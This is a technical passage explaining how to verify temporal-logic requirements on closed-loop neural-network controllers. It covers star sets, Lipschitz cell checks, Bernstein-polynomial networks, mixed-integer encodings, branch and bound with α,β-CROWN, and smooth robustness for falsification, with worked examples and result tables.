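For x = 0.3 and y = −0.5, the four inputs are −0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and −0.8, so the ReLUs output 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0. The weights for the minimum give −0.1 − 0.4 = −0.5, and those for the maximum give −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3. (The paper prints the matrices for the maximum in the wrong order, but the weights are correct.)

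### From one operator to a whole formula

The first layer of STL2NN holds the state at every step of the trace, and the second computes the value of every atom at each step. The remaining layers compute the formula's tree of minima and maxima.

Evaluating "always" over a long window means finding the minimum of many values. Hashemi and colleagues compare the values in pairs, because comparing them one after another would make the network very deep. With seven values, the first round leaves three minima and one unpaired value, which a linear unit copies to the next layer. The second round reduces these four values to two, and the third reduces them to one. A chain of comparisons would take six rounds instead of three.

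In the robot's formula G[0,10] F[0,3] c, each "eventually" compares four values in two rounds, and the "always" compares eleven values in four rounds. If the outer window had a thousand steps, the "always" would need only ten rounds. So the depth of STL2NN grows with the logarithm of the trace length, and at most in proportion to the number of operators in the formula. But the layers can be very wide, because they process all the time windows in parallel.

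### The closed loop as one network

STL2NN takes the whole trace as input, but a closed loop produces one state at a time. A layer in a feed-forward network also receives only the output of the layer before it, so Hashemi and colleagues make each block of their unrolled network pass on all the earlier states. The first block takes the starting state s₀ and outputs s₀ and s₁. The second copies both and computes s₂ from s₁, and so on up to the horizon. For the cleaning robot, which has two coordinates and a horizon of 13, the last block outputs 28 numbers, 26 of them copies. They call this a trapezium network because each block is wider than the one before.

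Joining the trapezium network to STL2NN gives a single function from the starting state to the robustness value:

R(s₀) = ρ(φ, σ, 0), where σ is the trace that starts at s₀.

The formula holds on S if the lowest output of R over S is positive, so verification means finding the output range of one network. If the controller and the plant model consist of linear maps and ReLUs, the joined network does too, and exact methods for ReLU networks apply to it. If the plant model was learned from data, the result holds for that model and does not account for the model's error.

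The joined network can be very deep. In their first experiment, the controller has six hidden layers and the plant model has three. A single step has only 87 ReLUs, but 100 steps make a network of 900 layers and about 8,700 ReLUs.

### The same formula with different bounds

Two encodings that compute the same robustness value can give different bounds. The two-step example has outputs y₀ = x + 0.5 and y₁ = 0.5 − x for x between −1 and 1, so the true minimum of max(y₀, y₁) is 0.5.

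Suppose a verifier first bounds each output between −0.5 and 1.5 and then applies interval arithmetic to the four-ReLU maximum. These bounds only place y₀ + y₁ between −1 and 3, so the first two ReLUs contribute at least −0.5 and the other two at least 0. The resulting lower bound is −0.5, no better than the one from the interval rule for "eventually".

If the verifier first writes the sum and the difference as functions of x, it gets

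y₀ + y₁ = 1 and y₀ − y₁ = 2x.

The first two ReLUs now contribute exactly 0.5 and the other two still contribute at least 0, so the lower bound is 0.5, the true minimum. This simplification is easy because the layer that computes y₀ and y₁ is linear, so a verifier can merge it with the linear step that feeds the ReLUs. Under interval arithmetic, the merger would not improve the bound for the one-ReLU form, y₁ + ReLU(y₀ − y₁). That bound would remain −0.5 because the separate y₁ can be as low as −0.5 and the ReLU as low as 0.

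For "always", a ReLU encoding can give a worse bound than the interval rule, as the triangle relaxation did for "and". With interval arithmetic, the tree of four-ReLU minima loses more as the number of atoms grows. These are the lower bounds when each atom's value can vary independently between 0 and 1:

| Number of atoms | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval rule for "always" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interval arithmetic on the ReLU tree | −1 | −3 | −7 |

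The cause is again dependency loss, which grows with each round of the tree. Writing a formula as a network therefore makes more verifiers available, but their bounds are tight only if they track how the quantities depend on one another.

### Star sets

Hashemi and colleagues use star sets, which describe all the quantities in a layer in terms of the same few variables. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, give a complete formal account. A star consists of a centre c, generator vectors v₁, …, vₘ and a list of linear inequalities on variables α₁, …, αₘ. It represents all the points

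c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

whose variables satisfy the inequalities. A weighted sum changes only the centre and the generators. To cut a star along a plane, one adds an inequality to the list. According to *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool built around star sets, both operations are easier with stars than with ordinary descriptions of polyhedra.

If a ReLU's input is negative on part of the star and positive on the rest, the exact method cuts the star in two at zero. It sets the ReLU's output to 0 on the negative part and leaves the positive part unchanged. The network's output is then a union of stars, and linear programs find the lowest and highest values in each.

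In the two-step example, the starting star is the interval from −1 to 1, with one variable α equal to the input x. The outputs form the star (0.5, 0.5) + α(1, −1), which is a line segment, whereas the interval method would enclose it in a square. The inputs to the four ReLUs of the maximum are 1, −1, 2α and −2α. The third changes sign at α = 0, so the method splits the star there. This also fixes the sign of the fourth on each piece, so the method ends with two stars instead of four. The robustness value is 0.5 + α on the star where α ≥ 0 and 0.5 − α on the star where α ≤ 0, which gives the exact range from 0.5 to 1.5.

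If the lower end of the range had been negative, the linear program would also have given a value of α where the output is negative. Since α describes the input as well as the output, the exact method can turn any violation into a concrete counterexample.

In the worst case, the number of stars doubles with every ReLU. The approximate method avoids this by keeping a single star. For each ReLU whose input can have either sign, it adds a new variable for the output and the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation. The computed output range may then be wider than the true range, though in the two-step example it is still exact.

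In early comparisons on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, star sets were faster than Reluplex, the 2017 solver by Katz and colleagues. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that, on average, Tran and colleagues' exact star-set method was almost 19 times as fast as Reluplex and their approximate method about 118 times as fast. Size remains the main obstacle for the exact method, which *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes as often infeasible for high-dimensional systems or very large networks.

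### Reaching a target and keeping a distance

Hashemi and colleagues' first experiment used a system with two state variables. The controller had to bring the system into a target region between steps 75 and 100 and keep it out of two unsafe regions throughout. The starting states filled a square with sides of 0.1. The plant model was a ReLU network trained on a million transitions from the system's equations. A second task of the same kind had three state variables and a horizon of 50.

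The third task was adaptive cruise control, where a car has to keep its distance from the car ahead. Under the formula, if the gap falls below 10 + 1.4v at any of the first 50 steps, where v is the car's own speed, it must exceed 12 + 1.4v within three steps. They ran this task with a learned plant model and again without friction, which makes the true plant linear.

| Task | Layers for trace / formula | Exact range of ρ | Time | Approximate range of ρ | Time |
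|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach and avoid, two variables | 900 / 15 | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 s | −0.0319 to 0.0256 | 35 s |
| Reach and avoid, three variables | 400 / 14 | 0.00576 to 0.00581 | 1,903 s | −0.0308 to 0.0136 | 43 s |
| Cruise control, learned plant | 265 / 9 | 15.91 to 38.47 | 260 s | 11.69 to 41.66 | 24 s |
| Cruise control, linear plant | 159 / 9 | 17.09 to 38.96 | 139 s | 17.09 to 38.97 | 5.5 s |

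The exact method verified all four cases. The approximate method verified both versions of cruise control but neither reach-and-avoid task. Its lower bound has to be tighter when the system satisfies its formula by a smaller margin. On the first reach-and-avoid task, the bound was only 0.047 below the true minimum, but the true minimum was 0.015, so the bound was negative and the result was inconclusive. With the learned cruise-control model, the bound was 4.2 below the true minimum, but the true minimum was nearly 16, so the bound was still positive.

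### More demanding formulas

Hashemi and colleagues also tested how the cost grows with the formula. They used a small artificial system with eight ReLUs in the controller and eight in the plant model. It had to visit several regions in order, each within a time window that starts from the previous visit. The simplest formula was

F[5,8] (in P₁ ∧ F[20,24] in P₄),

and the others added regions in between.

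| Regions, in order | Horizon | Layers for trace / formula | Exact range of ρ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁, P₄ | 32 | 64 / 10 | 0.1033 to 0.2000 | 78 s |
| P₁, P₂, P₄ | 35 | 70 / 16 | 0.1033 to 0.1735 | 1,955 s |
| P₁, P₂, P₃, P₄ | 35 | 70 / 18 | 0.1032 to 0.1462 | 2,369 s |
| The same, with the last window one step later | 36 | 72 / 18 | −0.3271 to 0.1040 | 1,023 s |

Adding P₂ made the run take 25 times as long, although the trace grew by only three steps. Most of the extra work therefore probably came from the formula, whose comparisons also split stars in two. The last formula is the same as the one before it, except that the final visit must come 9 to 10 steps after the third instead of 8 to 9. The exact method rejected this formula, and because the range it computes has no approximation error, some starting state violates the formula in this model.

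These runs had at most 576 ReLUs for the trace, yet two of them took longer than the first reach-and-avoid task, which had 8,700. One likely reason is that their starting square was ten times as wide. A ReLU splits a star only if the ReLU's input changes sign within that star, so the size of S can affect the running time more than the size of the network does.

Dividing S into pieces can therefore help. In another experiment, a controller with three layers of 30 ReLUs had to steer a linear system into smaller and smaller regions over 60 steps. The exact method was too slow on the full starting square, so Hashemi and colleagues divided it into 25 smaller ones. All 25 passed, and the lowest robustness value was 0.18. Checking them took about 4.3 hours in total, ranging from under 6 seconds for the fastest square to 53 minutes for the slowest. Some of the slowest squares were next to very fast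 ones, so the total would have been hard to predict.

### Controllers without ReLUs

The exact star method needs piecewise-linear networks. A tanh unit is curved, so it cannot be split into a finite number of linear pieces. Tools such as CROWN can still bound the output of a joined network with tanh units, but the bounds may not settle whether the formula holds. Hashemi and colleagues propose a second method, which tests a few starting states and proves that the robustness value cannot change much between them.

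It relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

|R(s) − R(s′)| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖

for all starting states s and s′ in a region. If L = 2, for example, moving the starting state by 0.1 changes the robustness value by at most 0.2.

Suppose the region is a box, or cell, with diagonal ε, and the lowest robustness value at its corners is m > 0. No point s in the cell is further than ε from any corner, so

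R(s) ≥ m − Lε.

The right side is positive if ε < m/L, so a cell that passes this test satisfies the formula everywhere. Because the nearest corner is never more than ε/2 away, the weaker condition ε < 2m/L would be enough, and would allow cells twice as wide.

The full method divides S into cells and evaluates R at the corners of each. If R is negative at any corner, that corner is a counterexample and the search stops. Otherwise, the method sets aside the cells that pass the test, divides the rest into smaller cells, and repeats.

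The hard part is finding L. Multiplying together the largest possible stretch of each layer gives a valid value, but usually a far too large one. Hashemi and colleagues use semidefinite programming instead. If the slope of an activation function always lies between k₁ and k₂, and a change u in its input causes a change v in its output, then

(v − k₁u)(k₂u − v) ≥ 0.

Each neuron has one such inequality. The semidefinite program combines them, with a non-negative weight on each, to prove the smallest L it can for the whole network. Limits on the neurons' inputs narrow the range of slopes and so reduce L. Hashemi and colleagues get these limits using CROWN for the trace and approximate stars for the formula.

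### Tests with tanh networks

The first test had a controller and a plant model with five tanh units each. The system had to reach one region after 3 to 6 steps and a second region 9 to 13 steps later, starting from anywhere in a square with sides of 1.

| Round | Side of each cell | Cells tested | Cells that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 32 | 32 |

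The whole run took 90 seconds. A second system, with equations that changed over time and a horizon of 50, took about 6 minutes for each of 64 cells.

The largest test was a model of a quadrotor with six state variables, which had to reach one of two target regions within 20 steps while avoiding an obstacle. The starting position could vary in three dimensions, and the starting velocity was zero. Hashemi and colleagues divided the starting positions into 64 cubes. Most cubes took about 40 minutes to check, but some took much longer, which raised the average to 125 minutes. Checking them one after another would have taken more than five days.

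The number of dimensions is a serious limitation. A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, and halving all its sides splits it into 2ⁿ smaller boxes. If the starting velocity had also varied, each box would have had 64 corners instead of 8.

### Is the second method complete?

Hashemi and colleagues describe both methods as sound and complete. This is correct for exact stars on piecewise-linear networks, given enough time and memory, but the second method is complete only under two conditions.

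First, the method needs a usable value of L. A value that the semidefinite program finds for one cell also holds for every smaller cell inside it, so the test becomes easier to pass as the cells shrink. But the solver may fail to find a value, or find one so large that the method would need an impractical number of cells. Hashemi and colleagues had the second problem when they tried plants described by general nonlinear differential equations, and they got no conclusive results.

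Second, the true minimum must not be zero. If it is positive, all sufficiently small cells pass. If it is negative, a small region of starting states around the worst one also violates the formula. Cells that overlap this region can never pass, so the method keeps dividing them until a corner falls inside it. If the minimum is zero, the method may run for ever. This happens, for example, when R(x) = |x − 1/3| for x between 0 and 1, L = 1, and the method always halves its cells. No corner lands on 1/3, so the method never finds a value of zero or below. The cell that contains 1/3 never passes either, because the value at the corner nearest 1/3 is always smaller than the cell's width.

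A small positive minimum is enough for completeness in theory, but the method can then need a very large number of cells. If S is a unit square, L = 10 and the minimum is 0.1, cells near the minimum need a diagonal below 0.01. Covering the whole square with cells that small would take about 20,000 of them, or 2 million if the minimum were 0.01. The method reduces this number by using larger cells where the robustness value is higher.

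### Smooth versions for training

Since STL2NN is an ordinary network, a training program can pass gradients through it to a controller. *Scaling Learning based Policy Optimization for Temporal Logic Tasks* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2024) does this with a smooth version that replaces the ReLUs with softplus or swish functions. The minimum becomes x − softplus(x − y) and the maximum becomes y + swish(x − y). Because softplus is always above the ReLU and swish is never above it, the result never exceeds the true robustness value. Any trace with a positive smooth value therefore satisfies the formula.

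This does not cover starting states that the training did not sample. The same paper notes that checking all of them with the 2023 method may be too hard over long horizons. Some of its tasks have thousands of steps, and it relies on statistical guarantees for these instead.

### Bernstein polynomials

In *RampoNN*, Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) replace the ReLUs in STL2NN with polynomials. They aim to find faults in control software and need fast bounds on the robustness value for many sets of traces. They argue that approximate methods give very loose bounds on deep ReLU networks.

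The polynomials are in Bernstein form, which makes them easy to bound. At every point of its interval, a Bernstein polynomial of degree n is a weighted average of its n + 1 coefficients, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so its value always lies between the smallest and largest coefficients. Khedr and Shoukry (2023), in *DeepBern-Nets*, introduced networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials with learned coefficients. To bound such a network on a small part of its input range, they recompute the coefficients for that part by repeated averaging, which gives tighter bounds.

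In the formula network, only the distance |x − y| needs an approximation. Tsujio and colleagues take the values of |d| at evenly spaced points as the coefficients. On the interval from −2 to 2, degree 2 gives the coefficients 2, 0 and 2, which define the polynomial

B(d) = 1 + d²/4.

This matches |d| at both ends but is 1 too high at d = 0. A higher degree reduces the error slowly, to 0.75 for degree 4 and about 0.2 for degree 64.

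In the two-step example, the sum of the outputs is 1 and their difference is d = 2x, so the approximate maximum is (1 + B(d))/2. B's coefficients imply that B is at least 0, so the approximate maximum is at least 0.5. But it can be up to 0.5 higher than the true maximum, so Tsujio and colleagues' method would subtract this error, leaving a lower bound of 0. They require a positive bound, so the result would be "uncertain". Dividing the interval at d = 0 changes the coefficients to 2, 1, 1 on the left and 1, 1, 2 on the right. B is then at least 1, and the lower bound is (1 + 1)/2 − 0.5 = 0.5, the true minimum.

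B(d) is never below |d|, so the approximate maximum is never too low and the approximate minimum is never too high. A formula that contains only "and" and "always" uses only minima, so its approximate value is already a valid lower bound on the true one. One of the two requirements in the *RampoNN* experiments, that the water in a tank must never rise above a certain height, is of this kind.

Polynomials do not restore relations that the verifier has already discarded. If the verifier bounds y₀ and y₁ separately before they enter the formula network, it has to allow for a sum as low as −1. With degree 2, the lower bound is −0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = −1, which is worse than the −0.5 from the interval rule. The algorithm in *RampoNN* computes the reachable states before passing them to the formula network, so this loss can occur if it passes them as separate ranges.

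The published comparison of bounds concerns the plant models. Tsujio and colleagues trained ReLU and Bernstein networks on the same data. They then measured how much larger the computed box of reachable states was than the box around 10 million random samples. For the water tank, they obtained these results:

| Hidden layers | ReLU network, bounds from α-CROWN | Bernstein network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 128 | 4.2 times as large | 1.9 times |
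| 3 layers of 512 | 21 times | 2.6 times (degree 3) |
| 4 layers of 1,024 | 220 times | 2.5 times |

The advantage grew with network size, from modest to very large. On a car-engine model, the box for the largest Bernstein network had 20 times the volume of the sampled one. For a ReLU network with the same number and size of layers, the ratio was about 18,700. The paper's text gives the excess for the Bernstein network as 19 per cent, but the volumes in its table imply 1,900 per cent.

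The experiment tested only the plant models, so these numbers don't measure how much the polynomial version of the formula contributes. The two kinds of network also learned different functions from the same data, and the ReLU networks fitted the water tank data much less well. The exact star method found the true range for several ReLU formulas, so looseness isn't inherent to them.

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026), a more recent paper on Bernstein networks, also keeps track of how quantities depend on the input. It encloses each activation function between two parallel lines. The first and last coefficients give the slope of the lines, and a simple calculation with all the coefficients gives the gap between them. Substituting these lines backwards through the network gives linear bounds in terms of the input, much as CROWN does for ReLU networks. In the two-step example, such bounds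 would keep the sum of the outputs at exactly 1.

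## Can the minimum be found exactly?

Exact star sets find the true minimum by cutting the input set wherever a ReLU's input changes sign. Two other exact approaches are common. Mixed-integer programming writes the network and the formula as linear constraints, in which some variables must be 0 or 1, and leaves the case distinctions to a general-purpose solver. Branch and bound divides the problem into parts and quickly computes a lower bound on each. Both can take exponential time in the worst case, and their running time depends heavily on how many case distinctions they can avoid.

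### Binary variables for the network

Suppose a ReLU has input z, with limits l and u, and output a. If l ≥ 0, the output is z, and if u ≤ 0, it is 0, so one linear equation is enough. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, which means that the limits leave its sign undecided. The encoding then adds a binary variable δ and four inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 1, the last inequality becomes a ≤ z, so a = z. With δ = 0, the third becomes a ≤ 0, so a = 0, and the second then forces z ≤ 0.

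A mixed-integer solver starts by letting every δ take any value from 0 to 1. This gives a linear program whose minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. In this program, the largest value a can take for a given z is u(z − l)/(u − l), reached at δ = (z − l)/(u − l), where its two upper limits are equal. This is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. If the solution has a fractional δ, the solver solves the problem with δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately.

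Many encodings use a single constant M in place of u and −l:

a ≤ Mδ and a ≤ z + M(1 − δ).

M must be at least as large as both |l| and |u|. If it is too small, the constraints exclude real behaviour and can hide a violation. If it is too large, the constraints are still correct, but the starting relaxation is loose, because the upper edge becomes (z + M)/2. For the earlier requirement 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) ≥ 0, with x between −1 and 1, the two upper edges add up to M, so the first lower bound is 1.5 − M:

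| M | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound before any branching | 0.5 | −0.5 | −8.5 |

The true minimum is 0.5, and the solver eventually finds it for all three values of M. It proves this immediately with M = 1 but has to branch first with M = 2 or M = 10.

Exact solvers therefore benefit from good bounds too. In the earlier closed loop, which halves the position at each step, interval limits would give M = 58 for a ReLU applied to the position after ten steps, although M = 0.001 would be enough. Xu and colleagues note that better preprocessing in MIPVerify, an integer-programming verifier, shrank the search space at least tenfold.

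### Binary variables for the formula

The formula adds its tree of minima and maxima. When the solver minimises, a maximum needs only inequalities, and a minimum at the top of the formula splits into separate problems. A minimum r = min(r₁, …, rₖ) underneath a maximum needs binary variables b₁, …, bₖ:

b₁ + … + bₖ = 1 and r ≥ rⱼ − M(1 − bⱼ) for each j.

Exactly one bⱼ is 1, and r ≥ rⱼ applies in full only for that j. For the others, subtracting M stops the inequality from constraining r if M is large enough. Minimising r then gives the smallest rⱼ.

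The formula F[0,10] G[0,3] c (four consecutive steps at a charger) contains eleven minima with four entries each. If c is a single atom with value cₜ at step t, this encoding uses 44 binary variables. The windows overlap, so one variable dₜ per step is enough:

- r ≥ cₜ − M(1 − dₜ) for t = 0, …, 13
- dₜ + dₜ₊₁ + dₜ₊₂ + dₜ₊₃ ≥ 1 for t = 0, …, 10.

Setting dₜ = 1 marks step t as one where the robot is supposed to be away from the charger, and every window must contain a marked step. There are now 14 binary variables. As few as three marked steps, such as 3, 7 and 11, can be enough for a violation.

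Another option is to rewrite the formula with the minimum on top. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues prove that ρ always equals a maximum of minima of atom values, and applying this to the negated formula gives a minimum of maxima. Take F[0,1] G[0,2] (q ≥ 0), and let qₜ be the atom's value at step t. A violation needs a failure in steps 0 to 2 and another in steps 1 to 3, which makes nine combinations. But a failure at step 1 or step 2 is enough for both windows, and without one, steps 0 and 3 must both fail. Therefore

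ρ = min( q₁, q₂, max(q₀, q₃) ).

The verifier can solve three separate problems, none of which needs binary variables for the formula. The number of problems can grow exponentially with the formula's length, so the rewriting doesn't always help.

### A comparison on image captions

In 2020, Dathathri compared interval bounds with an integer-programming verifier that Wang and colleagues had published the year before. The task was captioning images of handwritten digits. The formula requires that, at some step, the end marker scores at least as high as every other symbol, which makes it the maximum over steps of a minimum over symbols. An image with three digits has four steps and ten other symbols, so the encoding above would use 40 binary variables for the formula alone. The ReLUs and the network's choice of a symbol at each step need additional binary variables.

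The table shows the percentage of test images for which each method proved the formula. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Largest change to a pixel | Integer programming, normally trained network | Interval bounds, network trained to be verifiable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 83.00% | 99.01% |
| 0.02 | None within 30 minutes | 98.95% |
| 0.3 | None within 30 minutes | 94.3% |

The two methods ran on different networks, so the table compares two combinations of training and verification. It is not evidence that interval bounds are the stronger method. On a normally trained gated network for the same task, interval bounds verified no images, even for changes of 0.1. The verifiable network was slightly less accurate, with 93.9% of symbols correct instead of 96.4%.

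Integer programming may have failed in some cases because the formula was false, and no sound method can verify a false formula. A gradient attack with 10,000 steps made the normally trained gated network produce an overlong caption for about two thirds of the images at 0.1, and for every image at 0.3. The solver worked on a ReLU network, because linear constraints can't express the products in gated networks, so the attack results only hint at how often the formula was false in the solver's cases.

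### Fewer binary variables

One improvement to integer programming since then uses the fact that a ReLU is the maximum of z and 0. Suppose we want to minimise 2a₁ − 3a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are ReLU outputs. Lowering a₁ lowers the objective, so the constraints a₁ ≥ 0 and a₁ ≥ z₁ are enough to encode a₁. Raising a₂ lowers the objective, so a₂ needs a binary variable to keep it from exceeding the maximum of z₂ and 0.

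Xu and colleagues build their encoding, SART, on this difference. A verifier finds a neuron's lower and upper limits by solving a minimisation and a maximisation. Each unstable ReLU in the layer just before the neuron needs a binary variable in only one of these two problems, which halves the number of binary variables for that layer. Those in earlier layers appear in the constraints but not in the objective, so each still needs a binary variable. Xu and colleagues prove that a complete encoding cannot use fewer binary variables unless P = NP.

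LayerABS, a complete verifier, has three stages. It first tries linear bounds, then encodes only the last two layers exactly, and encodes the whole network only if that fails. The tests used classifiers of handwritten digits, with 100 images per network and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. On the network with six layers of 100 neurons, the first stage proved 32 images safe, the second proved 49 and the third proved one more. The table gives the number of images each verifier left undecided on three of the six networks.

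| Verifier | 5 layers of 50 | 6 layers of 100 | 9 layers of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerABS | 13 | 17 | 25 |
| MIPVerify | 20 | 34 | 47 |
| Marabou | 48 | 58 | 60 |
| β-CROWN, on a GPU | 53 | 49 | 41 |

Most of the advantage seems to come from the staged procedure. When Xu and colleagues used the standard encoding in LayerABS, LayerABS left at most two more images undecided on any network, though it was also slower.

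The β-CROWN row probably understates what that family of tools can do. β-CROWN reported no counterexamples on any of the six networks, while LayerABS found 12 on the smallest. A quick gradient attack, which α,β-CROWN normally runs first, might have found some of them. Xu and colleagues also used default settings, whereas developers choose the settings for their own tools in the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported that a team led by Huan Zhang, one of the researchers behind α,β-CROWN, had just won that competition for the fourth year in a row. Even so, the LayerABS results show that integer programming can still compete on small networks.

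### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers already use branch and bound, with a linear program for each part. Verifiers built for neural networks use cheaper bounds, such as those from CROWN, and compute them for many parts at once. The procedure is:

1. Compute a lower bound ω on the robustness value over one part of the problem.
2. If ω ≥ 0, discard the part, because the formula holds there.
3. If some input in the part has ρ < 0, stop, because the formula is false.
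4. Otherwise, split the part in two and repeat.

The procedure splits only the parts of S whose bounds suggest a violation, so easy regions take little computation. If no such parts remain, the formula holds on all of S. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses the term "false alarm" for a bound that suggests a violation where there is none.

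The two-step example shows how much one split can do. The outputs are y₀ = x + 0.5 and y₁ = 0.5 − x, and the formula requires at least one of them to be non-negative. Plain interval bounds give:

| Range of x | y₀ | y₁ | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 |

No single time step works for every input in the range, but after the split, step 1 works for the left half and step 0 for the right half. Both halves have ω = 0.5, and the input x = 0 has ρ = 0.5, so the minimum is exactly 0.5. A verifier that checks only the sign of the minimum could split the range anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5.

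With several inputs, the verifier has to choose which range to halve. The simplest rule is to halve the widest. Li and colleagues often prefer to multiply each range's width by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear lower bound, and halve the range with the largest product. If the bound is 4x₁ + 0.5x₂ plus a constant, and the widths are 0.1 and 0.6, the products are 0.4 and 0.3, so the verifier halves the range of x₁ even though the range of x₂ is six times as wide.

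Splitting inputs works well for closed loops with few state variables. The cleaning robot has two starting coordinates however long the horizon is, while the number of ReLUs grows with every step. An image has hundreds of pixels, and halving each pixel's range once would produce 2^n parts for n pixels. For such inputs, verifiers usually split on the sign of a neuron instead.

### Splitting on a neuron's sign

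Fixing the sign of a ReLU's input makes the ReLU linear, but the bound may not improve. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies branch and bound to neural network controllers, explains that ordinary bound propagation cannot use the sign condition that defines each case.

In the two-step example, the formula's value is y₁ + ReLU(y₀ − y₁), and the ReLU's input is 2x. In the case 2x ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs 2x, so

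ρ = 0.5 − x + 2x = 0.5 + x.

The minimum over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 is −0.5, at x = −1. This input is outside the case because it violates the condition 2x ≥ 0, which the calculation has dropped.

β-CROWN puts the condition back with a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0. Wherever 2x ≥ 0, subtracting β·2x can only lower the expression, so

ρ ≥ 0.5 + x − 2βx.

With β = 0.5 the terms in x cancel, and the lower bound is 0.5. The case 2x ≤ 0 works the same way with the sign reversed. The verifier uses gradient ascent to adjust both β and the slopes α of the lines under the remaining ReLUs, which explains the name α,β-CROWN.

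A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of signs, so in principle the search always ends. Shmuel and Katz point out that the search tree can still become enormous, and that verifiers tighten their bounds after each split to slow its growth. Some tools also split the input range of curved activations such as tanh, which integer programming with linear constraints cannot represent exactly. No finite number of splits makes a curve linear, so if the true minimum is exactly zero, such a search can go on for ever, as can the cell-by-cell method for tanh controllers.

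### From a yes-or-no answer to a minimum

According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN usually begins with a gradient attack from many starting points. If the attack finds no violation, the tool computes bounds without splitting the problem. If those bounds are inconclusive, it starts branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts. A GPU can process tens of thousands of parts at once. The tool also searches for counterexamples within the parts, where they may be easier to find. If time runs out, it returns "unknown".

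The same search can find the minimum itself. The verifier keeps the lowest value of ρ that any tested input has produced, and discards every part whose lower bound is above it. If the lowest value so far is 0.2, a part with a lower bound of 0.25 cannot contain the minimum and can be discarded. A part with a lower bound of 0.05 has to stay, although it could be discarded if the proof needed only the sign of the minimum. Finding the minimum therefore usually takes more splitting than proving the formula. The search can stop when the lowest value found and the smallest remaining lower bound are close enough.

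Bisection can find the minimum using a verifier that returns only yes or no. It checks whether ρ can fall below 0.5, then below 0 or 1 depending on the result, and so on. Narrowing a range from −0.5 to 1.5 down to a width of 0.01 takes eight checks, each with its own search. An optimising extension of Marabou instead tracks the best value within a single search. In tests, it was faster than bisection, and faster than MIPVerify on some problems but slower on others.

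### Looking for the worst input

Falsifiers search for inputs with ρ < 0 to lower the upper bound on the minimum. Dathathri names S-TaLiRo and Breach, two temporal logic toolboxes that work on any system that can be simulated. They need no linear constraints or bounds for the network, so they can handle systems too large or irregular for a verifier.

When a search finds no violation, the minimum may still lie anywhere between the two bounds. Dathathri simulated the cleaning robot from a million random starting positions and found no violation for any of his controllers, including the ordinarily trained ones. Interval bounds could not certify the ordinarily trained controllers from all the cells. Either the formula held and the bounds were too loose, or the violations were too rare for random sampling to find.

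Gradients make the search more directed, but the minima and maxima in the formula limit what they reveal. In the corridor example, the formula G[0,2] F[0,1] (1 − p ≥ 0) had the atom values 0.6, −1.0, 0.3 and −0.5, and ρ was 0.3. That number comes entirely from step 2. A small change in any other atom leaves ρ as it was, so the gradient carries no information about the other steps. Leung and colleagues describe this problem and replace the minima and maxima with smooth versions. One of them is the log-sum-exp function,

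smax(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/k) log( exp(kx₁) + … + exp(kxₙ) ),

where k is a positive number that sets the sharpness. The smooth minimum is smin(x₁, …, xₙ) = −smax(−x₁, …, −xₙ).

For the corridor trace, the effect of k is as follows. The last four columns show how the gradient is divided among the atoms.

| k | Smoothed value | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.44 | 25% | 13% | 52% | 10% |
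| 10 | 0.23 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Exact ρ | 0.30 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A small k spreads the gradient over the trace but distorts the value. With k = 1, even the sign is wrong. Leung and colleagues suggest changing k during the search, so that k can start small and end large.

### When a smoothed value is a certificate

The error of the log-sum-exp function has a simple limit. The sum of n exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most n times as large. Taking logarithms and dividing by k gives

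max ≤ smax ≤ max + (log n)/k and min − (log n)/k ≤ smin ≤ min.

The smooth maximum is never below the true maximum, and the smooth minimum is never above the true minimum. In a nested formula, the errors add up along each path from the root to an atom. For the robot's formula G[0,10] F[0,3] c, with c again treated as a single atom, ρ is the minimum of eleven values, each of which is the maximum of four. For k = 10, the smoothed value is therefore at most (log 11)/10 ≈ 0.24 below ρ and at most (log 4)/10 ≈ 0.14 above it.

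A positive smoothed value does not prove that a trace satisfies the formula. If both outputs in an "eventually" over two steps are −0.05, the formula is false, but for k = 10 the smooth maximum is −0.05 + 0.069 = 0.019. For the robot's formula, a smoothed value of at least 0.14 is enough. To cover all of S, the verifier needs a certified lower bound of at least 0.14 on the smoothed value over S, and the lowest value found by gradient descent is not such a bound.

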